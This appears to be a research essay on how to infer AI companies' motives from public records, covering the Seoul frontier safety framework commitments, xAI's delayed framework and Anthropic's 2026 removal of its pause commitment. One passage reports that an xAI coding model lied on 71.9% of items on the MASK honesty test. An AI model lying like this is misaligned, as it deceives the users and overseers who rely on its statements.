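An official inquiry can get the explanation wrong even when it can compel testimony and collect all the documents it wants. The presidential commission was right about the seals and the pressure to launch, but it misread the rules, and people repeated its version for years. Vaughan corrected it largely with the commission's own documents, so the papers an inquiry collects may be more valuable than its conclusions.

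Vaughan's book came out ten years after the accident, largely because she had to learn NASA's procedures and technical vocabulary before she could tell whether a memo was alarming or routine. Someone studying a frontier lab will face the same difficulty with phrases such as "cannot rule out", which may be a serious warning in one team and standard wording in another.

Interviews wouldn't have been enough, because NASA's staff were unaware of many of the influences on them and so couldn't have reported them. This is another reason to prefer records from the time, besides the biases that Supran and Oreskes found in ExxonMobil's public statements.

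Researchers should also be slow to assume that managers calculated the costs and benefits of doing harm. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies. Only two contained evidence of careful weighing. Organisations might have hidden such calculations, so the true share could be higher. Still, the fact that an organisation stood to gain is not enough reason to give calculation a high prior probability.

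The DuPont case shows why it is better to ask what each motive explains than to ask whether a company acted from principle or for profit. A motive might explain the date of the decision, its scope, or why the company acted before others.

### How AI companies differ

NASA is a public agency, and its records reached a public archive because a president ordered an investigation into seven deaths. A frontier lab that weakens a safety commitment may cause no visible harm, so nobody may investigate. DuPont is more like a frontier lab because it was a private company and most of its files stayed closed. Maxwell and Briscoe relied partly on the cooperation of DuPont officials, which is partly why the company's motives remain less certain than NASA's.

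DuPont also gave up less than some labs would in a similar decision. It sold about $600 million of CFCs a year, but Falkner notes that this was only 2% of its revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI get almost all of their revenue from their models, although Google and Meta have other large businesses. DuPont could also hope to sell its CFC customers a more expensive replacement, while a lab that holds back its best model can offer its customers only a weaker one, or the same one later.

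The Montreal Protocol limited DuPont's competitors as well. Frontier labs face no comparable international limit on the models they may train or release, so a lab that stops alone has more reason to fear losing customers. Competition is therefore a more plausible explanation when a lab abandons a promise than it would have been if DuPont had abandoned one on CFCs after 1987.

The evidence that triggered DuPont's promise came mostly from scientists outside the company, who published their measurements of the ozone layer, so anyone could compare the publication date with the date of the decision. But frontier labs run many of the decisive tests themselves, so outsiders often can't tell when a lab learned that a model was approaching a threshold. Without that date, they can't reconstruct a sequence like the one from March 1988.

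Finally, the group responsible for Challenger's boosters had made decisions about the same design for almost ten years, so Vaughan could see its standards shift from flight to flight. But an AI lab may replace its models, its tests and the wording of its policy within a year. If it then accepts a result it would once have found alarming, it may have lowered its standards, or it may have learned that the old test was a poor measure of danger. To tell which happened, a researcher would need the lab's reasons for accepting each earlier result, written before anyone knew what the next model could do.

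## Why companies published safety frameworks, and why some were late

Twenty companies promised governments they would publish a frontier safety framework. By March 2025, twelve had published one, at least in draft. The dates and texts are public, but outsiders know very little about what happened inside the companies. The case therefore shows how much they can learn from timing, wording and comparisons between companies.

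### From the first framework to the Paris deadline

METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December (Pistillo 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*). Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework before the Seoul AI summit opened on 21 May 2024.

On that day, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the companies also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. In extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy the model.

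Companies were slow to publish frameworks at first. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four that September. The UK government's web page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added more signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. The final total was 20. About a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that companies announced more than half of the twelve in 2025, so at least seven must have appeared in the first three months of that year.

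| Record | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | |
| Published by the deadline or within about a month of it | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | Magic, Nvidia |
| Draft in February 2025, full version in August | xAI | |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | |
| Nothing by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

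The second row is approximate, but some companies were working to meet the deadline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* links to a copy of Amazon's framework whose file name includes "2-7-final-2-9", which seems to reflect a last round of edits between 7 and 9 February.

A company could also publish on time without doing everything it had promised. The Midas Project (2025) graded the 16 original signatories and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Meta was one of the ten, although it had published a framework. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Whether IBM and Samsung kept their promise depends on what counts as a framework. IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a policy for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

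### Four explanations and their predictions

Companies may have published because of the summit deadline, because they were imitating earlier frameworks, because they wanted to pre-empt regulation, or because they were worried about the risks. These explanations can be true together, and different ones may be true of different companies. They predict different things:

| Explanation | When companies publish | Companies that did not sign | Wording | Lobbying |
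|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit deadline | Shortly before February 2025 | Rarely publish | Follows the Seoul text | No clear prediction |
| Imitation | Soon after competitors do | Publish if their competitors have | Repeats earlier frameworks | No clear prediction |
| Pre-empting regulation | While a law is under discussion | Publish if the law would cover them | Leaves the company discretion | Companies argue that frameworks make strict laws unnecessary |
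| Concern about risk | When models become more dangerous | Publish if they are worried | Specific and costly promises | Companies support rules that bind everyone |

The Paris deadline fails a hoop test as an explanation of the first three frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published them before anyone had agreed to it. The first summit in the series, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, may still have influenced Anthropic. The British government announced that summit in June, and Anthropic published its policy about six weeks before it took place.

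The deadline could explain when the other nine companies published. If they had published at random times over the ten months from the Seoul summit to the end of March 2025, the chance of at least seven publishing in the last three months would be about 0.4%. The clustering is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, but something other than the deadline could have caused it.

Concern about risk might also have peaked that winter. In January, Pistillo described rapid progress in AI, including new models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. But a company that began writing its framework only after seeing those models would have had to work very quickly to finish by 10 February.

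The dates count against the idea that companies published frameworks to head off SB 1047, a strict California bill. It was before the legislature for much of 2024, until Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Companies with that aim would have had reason to publish before the veto, but only four frameworks existed by then. The dates fit European rules better. In January 2025, the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act already included a commitment for signatories to adopt a safety framework. This could explain why companies were writing frameworks that winter, though not why Amazon finished in the days before the summit.

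*Signatories.* All twelve companies that published frameworks also signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek did not sign, and it doesn't appear on METR's list. The deadline explanation therefore passes another hoop test, but an easy one, because a company that already planned to publish a framework had little to lose by signing. Magic, a start-up that develops AI for coding, may be such a company. Three of the four frameworks in the September 2024 count came from original signatories, and the fourth was almost certainly from Magic, which was added to the government's list only later.

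Signing was also not enough to make a company publish a framework. Mistral AI's failure to publish was especially conspicuous at the summit in Paris, where the company is based. In December 2025, METR still listed it among the companies without a framework. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one either. Pistillo mentions a separate set of safety commitments by 17 Chinese developers, so Chinese companies may have cared more about promises made at home.

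METR identified nine components that the first three frameworks had in common, such as capability thresholds and security for model weights. As of March 2025, the nine later frameworks included just over six of these on average. This overlap may reflect imitation, but it could also come from the Seoul text, which asks for several of the same things. Only four of the nine later frameworks included conditions for halting development, although the Seoul text and all three earlier frameworks had them.

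Individual phrases are better evidence of copying. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Thresholds". The similarity is close to smoking-gun evidence that Amazon's staff borrowed from Google DeepMind, directly or through someone else, but it doesn't show that Amazon published its framework because Google DeepMind had published one.

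Companies that copied one another did not copy the most demanding parts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the twelve frameworks a median score of 18%, but calculates that a company adopting the best practice of each peer would score 54%. The paper also finds that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. We would expect this wording from a company that wanted to meet a deadline or keep its freedom under future laws. But a company worried about the risks might write the same way if it did not yet know which safeguards would work, so the vague language is only straw-in-the-wind evidence against concern as a motive.

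The best public evidence about lobbying comes from one company, and from much later. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish frameworks. This counts against the idea that Anthropic wanted voluntary policies to replace legislation. But a company might also support such a law because it was worried about the risks, or because the law resembled what it already did. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047. The endorsement is therefore only weak, "straw-in-the-wind" evidence about Anthropic's motives, and it is not evidence about Amazon's or Naver's.

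Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that legislators built their laws around the voluntary frameworks because they could not pass anything without working with the industry's existing approach. The frameworks therefore influenced the laws, but companies may not have intended this when they published the frameworks. What the companies' lobbyists told legislators in 2024 would be better evidence of intent.

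The deadline best explains when most of the later companies published, and earlier frameworks explain some of what they wrote. Neither explains why 16 companies agreed to a deadline in May 2024. The texts and dates are compatible with the companies being worried about the risks, hoping to avoid stricter rules, or not wanting to refuse two governments in public.

### What comparing companies adds

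Amazon's publication date would be weak evidence on its own. The company might have hired a new head of safety the previous autumn, or needed a framework for a model it was about to release. Such reasons are unlikely to have affected seven companies in the same three months. Comparing companies can therefore rule out explanations specific to one company, which is difficult to do with a single case.

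Cohere and Mistral AI both signed at Seoul, and both are much smaller than Google or Microsoft, but only Cohere published. A researcher who studied only Cohere might conclude that the deadline was enough to make it publish. Comparing the two companies raises the more useful question of what happened at Cohere that did not happen at Mistral. Answering it would require evidence from inside the companies, such as who was responsible for the framework and whether a senior manager asked about it before the summit.

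The main weakness of the comparison is that companies watch one another, while the 0.4% figure is based on the assumption that each chose its date independently. If Microsoft hurried because Meta had published, and Amazon hurried because Microsoft had, the three dates are partly evidence of the same decision. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who objected in the 1880s that societies might share a custom because they had borrowed it from one another. Nine similar frameworks likewise count as fewer than nine independent observations, though nobody knows how many.

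Companies' frameworks can also be similar because the companies took the same advice. METR summarised the elements of the first three frameworks in August 2024, and it offers to help labs that are considering a policy. METR (2025) released an example framework into the public domain so that any company could use its wording. That version dates from August 2025, too late to have influenced the frameworks published before the Paris summit, but it could explain similarities between later revisions.

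Dated drafts would help separate these possibilities. If Microsoft had a nearly complete text before Meta published, imitation could not explain most of its content. But Microsoft might still have released it in February because it didn't want to be the only large company without a framework. In that case, the deadline and imitation would both have contributed to the publication, and it would be a mistake to ask which one caused it.

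### xAI's missed dates

xAI missed two deadlines. The first was the Paris summit, for which it published only a draft, dated 10 February 2025. In the draft, xAI (2025) promised an updated version within three months. Many of its thresholds were placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 30%)" for a test of hacking ability.

Counting three months from 10 February puts the deadline at 10 May. Another copy of the draft is dated 20 February and makes the same promise, which would move the deadline to 20 May. Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* on 13 May that xAI had missed its deadline, so he must have been counting from the earlier date. The final version, dated 20 August, was about three months late by either count and six months late for the Paris summit deadline. Before then, xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without any safety reports, according to Nolan (2025) in *Elon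 Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

At least four explanations of the delay are plausible.

One explanation is that xAI put off the framework until Grok 4 was out. It did publish in that order, so this explanation passes a hoop test. Changes to the text also offer some support. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical blog post, points out that Grok 4 scored well above the draft's example thresholds for hacking tests, and that the final version dropped them. If xAI had foreseen these scores, it would have had a reason to wait. But the post also suggests that xAI may have decided these tests could no longer show that a model was safe. And the draft covered only "future models not currently in development". If xAI was already developing Grok 4 in February, the draft's terms would not have applied to it, and xAI would have had less reason to delay the framework.

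The work may have taken longer than expected. In the final framework, xAI (2025) describes an internal set of test questions developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and a list of critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons. Neither is in the draft, and both would have taken time. However, the framework sets only two numerical limits, on how often a model answers restricted questions and how often it lies on a test called MASK, and says that xAI plans to add more, so xAI was probably not waiting until all its thresholds were ready.

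A third explanation is that the framework was a low priority. According to the blog post, xAI had only a few safety staff. This explanation also fits what xAI did after publishing the framework, which required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which Gallagher reports scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. If xAI could set aside a limit so easily, it had little need to delay publishing it to protect a launch. This slightly favours low priority over the first explanation, although managers in May may have expected the limits to matter more than they did.

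Finally, European law may have affected when xAI finished its framework. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, less than three weeks before xAI published the final version. This could explain why xAI published in August, but not why it missed its May deadline.

The final framework does not explain the delay, and the public record is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. A researcher would need drafts from April and May, messages about the missed date, and the date when work on Grok 4 began. xAI's own dates also need checking, because according to the blog post, the company removed a reference to the UK AI Security Institute from Grok 4's model card on 21 or 22 August but left 20 August as the date of the card's last update.

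### How legal duties change the evidence

xAI's next framework came out on time. In a version dated 30 December 2025, two days before Senate Bill 53 took effect, xAI (2025) stated that it complied with the new law. Comparing xAI with itself removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between companies. It suggests that a legal deadline influenced xAI more than a voluntary one, although revising a framework in December was easier than writing one in February.

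The law also makes a framework weaker evidence of why a company published it. Suppose that, before the law, a company worried about catastrophic risk had a 90% chance of publishing a framework, and an unworried company had a 30% chance. Publication would then have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the company being worried. If the law raises those chances to 99% and 95%, the ratio falls to about 1.04. Researchers therefore learn almost nothing about a large developer's motives from its publication of a framework in 2026.

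The ratio began to fall before 1 January, because companies could see the law coming from at least September 2025 and could read drafts of the European code well before that. A framework published in late 2025 may therefore have been preparation for a legal duty. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major company to explain how it would comply, on 19 December. That was less than two weeks before the law took effect, so it is very weak evidence of enthusiasm.

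The promises a company makes beyond its legal duties are now more informative. Anthropic has two documents, its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law. Gallagher considers the second much thinner, because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The difference could show that Anthropic didn't want its stronger promises to be legally enforceable, but not that it took them lightly. The law can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, and even a company that fully intended to keep a promise might not want to risk a fine over an ambiguous sentence. Anthropic's decision two months later to drop its pause commitment needs a separate explanation.

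California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, while the European code requires its signatories only to give theirs to the EU's AI Office. A company covered only by the European code can therefore still choose whether to publish its framework. The California law exempts smaller companies, so a start-up that publishes a framework does so voluntarily, though perhaps because its customers or investors asked for one.

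## Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. This decision has left more public evidence than most others by frontier labs. The evidence includes every version of the policy, an official explanation, remarks by a founder to TIME magazine, and a long account by Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version. But most of the explanations come from people who supported the change, and no board papers or internal messages about it appear to be public.

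### What Anthropic had promised

Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both, whenever it could build models faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. In a footnote, it said that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

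Karnofsky now describes this as an implied commitment, and points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Evidence from the time suggests that the company presented it as firmer than that. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a critical essay, reproduces an online exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. Even so, it is fair to say that Anthropic abandoned a commitment in 2026, although it followed its own procedure for changing the policy.

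Anthropic had already made the promise more conditional in October 2024. GovAI explains that version 2.0 widened the emergency exception, so that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. By version 2.2, Anthropic had put this in a footnote and added that in that case it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

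The rule was otherwise still strict. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

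| Version | If safeguards are not ready | If competitors are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Use equivalent temporary measures; otherwise withdraw the model, delete its weights or pause training | May lower the required safeguards if a competitor passes or is about to pass a threshold without them |
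| 3.0, February 2026 | Assess the risk publicly and explain whether the benefits justify it | No promise to delay, except in the situations listed in an appendix |

### What replaced the promise

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. For AI that could dramatically speed up research, it recommends that every developer protect its model weights even against the best-resourced states. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of its AI development, and test its models' behaviour systematically. The change weakened Anthropic's promises about future safeguards, though GovAI notes that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

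In its new Risk Reports, Anthropic has to explain its decisions to continue. If it justifies a decision largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, the report needs approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its mission. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

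In the appendix on competitors, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which it defined at the time as those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

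In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation it said it was preparing for. By version 3.4, in July 2026, Anthropic had added that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which commits it only to considering a pause.

### Requirements that Anthropic had already loosened

Anthropic had already relaxed a demanding part of the policy before the February 2026 rewrite. In version 1.0, it promised to define ASL-4 before training a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. It dropped that promise in version 2.1, in March 2025, because it thought keeping it would add unnecessary complexity. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that May that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises by releasing Claude Opus 4. Obsolete later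 added that a marked-up copy linked from Anthropic's version history showed the changes, although the page itself did not highlight them.

Version 2.2, which narrowed the security requirements, took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The standard no longer required protection against "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who had continuing access to systems that process the model weights, or who could request temporary access. They could be a large share of its technical staff, but the number isn't public.

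Anthropic argued that theft was not the main danger at this level. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon, for example, would be more likely to trick the model into answering than to steal it. The timing suggests that the company may also have acted because it could not have met the broader standard before the release. Karnofsky later wrote that employees had disagreed about what the standard covered, and that stopping technical staff with authorised access from stealing the model would have been unrealistic in the time available. This makes it more likely that Anthropic narrowed the requirement partly because it wasn't ready. But if some staff had never thought the standard covered those insiders, the company may also have seen the change as a clarification.

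The episode is straw-in-the-wind evidence for the decision nine months later. Anthropic had changed a security requirement just before the requirement would have applied, so the company might do so again.

### Five explanations for the February decision

The *competition* explanation is easier to defend now than in 2023, when Anthropic refused to treat other companies' carelessness as an excuse. By 2026, Anthropic's main argument for the new policy was that competitors might continue while it paused. Its leaders may have feared losing customers, or they may have believed that the world would be less safe if a careful company dropped out. Either motive would have made them want to avoid pausing alone.

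Anthropic may instead have *learned that the rule was unworkable* because its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic gives the example of biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous knowledge. The company could then no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

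A third possibility is that *the required safeguards could not be ready in time*. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would need, at a minimum, security against theft by hostile states. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such protection by then without a pause that might last years, or restrictions with much the same effect, which would have made the promise very expensive to keep.

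*Government pressure* could have come from several sources. Anthropic was in a dispute with the US defence department over what the military could do with its models, and officials might not have wanted a supplier that had promised to stop development under some conditions. The federal government also favoured rapid AI development over new safety rules. In California, Senate Bill 53 had just made it risky for a company to publish a framework it might not follow.

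*Investors* had an obvious reason to dislike the promise to pause, because a long pause could have threatened Anthropic's survival. The governance commitments in version 2.2 no longer included Anthropic's 2023 promise to manage its finances for a pause. Someone considering a large investment in early 2026 might well have asked how likely a pause was.

### Records from before the decision

If thresholds were too ambiguous to apply, Anthropic should have had trouble with them before it decided to rewrite the policy. The explanation seems to pass this hoop test, because on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported such trouble with its threshold for automating AI research.

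However, the company was already drafting version 3.0, so whoever wrote the February statement may have known that it would help to justify the change. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which raised the same concern in November 2025, also came out after discussions of the rewrite had begun. Anthropic's compliance review of October 2024 is better evidence because it predates the earliest known discussion of the rewrite. In it, the company admitted that its techniques did not allow it to predict confidently the safety margin between a model and a threshold. The unworkable-rule explanation therefore passes the hoop test on a contemporaneous record that was probably not written to support version 3.0.

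Later revisions also suggest that the difficulty was real. Anthropic redefined the threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". By then, crossing the threshold no longer led automatically to a pause, so the company had less reason to exaggerate the problem.

But ambiguity doesn't fully explain why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Under version 2.2, the company had to assume that a model had crossed the threshold if its tests were inconclusive. Anthropic did this when it introduced ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without being sure the model needed them. Uncertainty about the next thresholds would have been a problem mainly because the safeguards they required were much harder to provide.

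### What Anthropic published on the day

In its official announcement, a retrospective account, Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy: ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that would be very hard for one company to meet. These statements are straw-in-the-wind evidence that the rule was unworkable and the safeguards weren't ready, because a company worried mainly about revenue could have given the same reasons.

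A more informative detail in the announcement is Anthropic's acknowledgement that it had been able to introduce ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. The company had no obvious reason to invent this, because it shows that the old approach had worked so far, which makes the case for the rewrite look weaker. It counts against the idea that the whole system was unworkable, and suggests that the problem lay with requirements that did not yet apply. Anthropic also wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels", which fits the explanation that safeguards would not be ready.

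Anthropic's evidence that those safeguards were impossible is less convincing. The company cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, concluded that SL5, its highest level of security, was not currently achievable. But GovAI equates the old policy's ASL-4 security standard with SL4, the level below. Under version 2.2, ASL-4 security was the minimum requirement, though a higher standard might be necessary. The RAND report therefore supports Anthropic's concern about later requirements, but doesn't prove that the company could not have met the next requirement.

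The policy published that day emphasizes competitors much more than the announcement does. In the introduction, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation had "not yet arisen". The competition explanation therefore fails a hoop test if it means that a careless competitor had already forced Anthropic to choose between pausing and falling behind, but it survives if it means that Anthropic was acting on what it expected competitors to do.

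The appendix supports this second version more strongly. By Yafeng Wang's method, the wording of the appendix is evidence of a concern about competitors, because it ties Anthropic's obligations to what they do. If Anthropic's only problem had been inconclusive tests, it would have had little reason to make delays depend on whether a competitor was close. The appendix is close to smoking-gun evidence that competitors influenced the decision, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic was worried about safety or sales.

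The promise to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead is weak evidence for the safety motive. Even a leading company loses revenue when it holds back a product, but Anthropic may never have such a lead or enough information to be sure of it.

### Jared Kaplan's remarks to TIME

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, was more direct about competitors. In remarks to TIME that Mowshowitz quotes, he said Anthropic didn't think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He added that a company that stopped while others continued would probably "lose relevance as an innovator". He also denied that the new policy was a U-turn.

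Kaplan's remarks are also a retrospective account. They are stronger evidence for competition than the announcement is for ambiguous thresholds, because companies usually prefer not to say that they weakened their safety promises because of competitors. But Kaplan also presented the decision as good for safety, which makes the admission less embarrassing. The remarks are therefore strong straw-in-the-wind evidence that competition mattered. They don't show when he reached this view or whether the rest of the leadership shared it.

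### Holden Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky helped METR develop the original idea of such policies in 2023, then advised Anthropic and joined it full-time in January 2025. He wrote that he began pushing for the new version the following month. He said he was mainly trying to correct design flaws, and denied that the revision was a response to high risks from current models or to a recent realisation that strong regulation was unlikely.

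This account is retrospective, and he had an interest in defending a policy he had largely designed. But someone who only wanted to make the company look good would be unlikely to write some of what he wrote. He said that declaring a model over one of the next thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He also said he had felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements.

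Karnofsky's account comes close to smoking-gun evidence for the unready-safeguards explanation. Suppose there was a 30% chance that he would describe this pressure if it had influenced the rewrite, and a 5% chance if it had not. His account would then multiply by six the odds that the pressure influenced the rewrite. A researcher might reasonably choose a lower ratio, because Karnofsky also used the pressure as an argument for changing the policy.

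He also argued that competitors would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and that announcing one in the current political climate would make the company look alarmist. He accepted that a pause could be right in some future circumstances, but thought nobody could define them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

Karnofsky seems to have held these views for a long time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and strongly criticised the change, agreed that Karnofsky's statements about the strength of the commitments had been consistent. Karnofsky is therefore less likely to have invented his reasons after the fact. But he didn't make the final decision. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy had to propose any change, and the board had to approve it after consulting the Trust. Karnofsky can therefore explain why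 he wanted the new policy much better than why the directors accepted it.

His arrival suggests a sixth explanation, a change of personnel. He joined full-time in the same month as the earliest known discussion of the new approach. This may help explain the proposal's timing, but he had no power to adopt it alone.

### What GovAI and the critics can establish

GovAI wrote its analysis after the decision and relied on published documents, so the analysis is mainly useful for establishing what changed. According to GovAI, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, kept it and used the exception for careless competitors, or dropped it openly. GovAI thinks the third option was the best, though it would have liked more unconditional commitments. This judgement about what Anthropic should have done is only straw-in-the-wind evidence of why it acted.

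The second option helps to test the competition explanation, because Anthropic could already use it to avoid falling behind a careless competitor and didn't need a new policy just for that. But this exception would not have applied if Anthropic reached a threshold first and no competitor was about to follow, so Anthropic would have had to pause. Mowshowitz makes the related point that the new policy leaves Anthropic free to cross a threshold first. Anthropic would therefore have had a stronger reason to rewrite the policy if it expected to be among the first to need safeguards it couldn't provide than if it only feared being overtaken.

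Karnofsky gave two more reasons for not waiting to use the exception. He worried that staff would have to work towards two incompatible plans, and that a last-minute reversal would teach other companies to discard promises as soon as they became inconvenient.

Critics provide better evidence about the promise than about Anthropic's motives. Habryka wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were aiming to protect the company from state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they failed. This is a retrospective account of private conversations, but it agrees with what Anthropic and Hubinger wrote at the time. If the account is accurate, some employees already knew that the safeguards might not be ready and were willing to pause, so unready safeguards alone would not explain the change. Either something also made a pause seem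 less acceptable, or these employees did not speak for the leadership.

Chris Painter of METR took the new policy as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. This supports both the unworkable-rule and unready-safeguards explanations, but only weakly, because he was commenting from outside the company. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had made promises it was never likely to keep, but that might be true whichever explanation is right.

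### What the dates rule out

The best public evidence about timing comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose comments Mowshowitz reproduces. Thomas says that many staff could read an early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, and that even more could see drafts close to the final text for at least three months before its release.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic widens the exception for careless competitors |
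| January 2025 | Staff can read an early discussion of a new approach |
| February 2025 | Karnofsky begins pushing for the rewrite |
| March and May 2025 | Anthropic publishes versions 2.1 and 2.2, which keep the pause commitment |
| By about late November 2025 | Many staff can see drafts close to version 3.0 |
| 10 February 2026 | Anthropic reports growing difficulty in ruling out a threshold |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 takes effect |

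Thomas gave these dates after the event, but many colleagues could have contradicted him if he was wrong. The dates also match Karnofsky's recollection, although the two men worked for the same company, so their accounts aren't fully independent.

The dispute with the defence department peaked in late February 2026, in the same week that Anthropic released the new policy. The dispute fails a hoop test as the original cause of the rewrite, because staff had been discussing the change for about a year and circulating near-final drafts for months. It could still have affected the final approval or the release date, since Mowshowitz received confirmation that the board had approved the changes only "very recently". But the department wanted fewer restrictions on how it could use Claude, and dropping the pause commitment did not loosen those restrictions. Anthropic was also publicly resisting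 the department at the time, which makes a concession on an unrelated policy less likely.

The dates also suggest that Senate Bill 53 didn't start the process, since Karnofsky began pushing for the change months before California enacted the law. And Anthropic already had a separate framework for complying with it. The law may still have made the company more cautious about what it promised.

The political climate in Washington is harder to rule out as a cause. Staff were discussing the new approach in January 2025, the month a new administration less interested in AI safety rules took office. Anthropic had originally hoped that evidence of dangerous capabilities would persuade governments to act, so that it wouldn't have to impose the costliest safeguards alone. By 2026, it had concluded that governments were unlikely to act soon. There is no public evidence, however, that officials pressed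 Anthropic to drop its promise.

The dates help answer an earlier objection to the competition explanation, which was that Anthropic kept the pause commitment in the March and May 2025 versions of its policy even though it already had strong competitors. Staff were already discussing a replacement by then, so Anthropic may have kept the commitment only because the replacement wasn't finished.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

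OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

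OpenAI's clause can't have led Anthropic to widen its own exception, because Anthropic had done that six months earlier. It also can't have started the discussion of version 3.0, which was under way by January 2025. It might later have strengthened the case for the rewrite by showing that a major competitor would not promise to hold back if others didn't.
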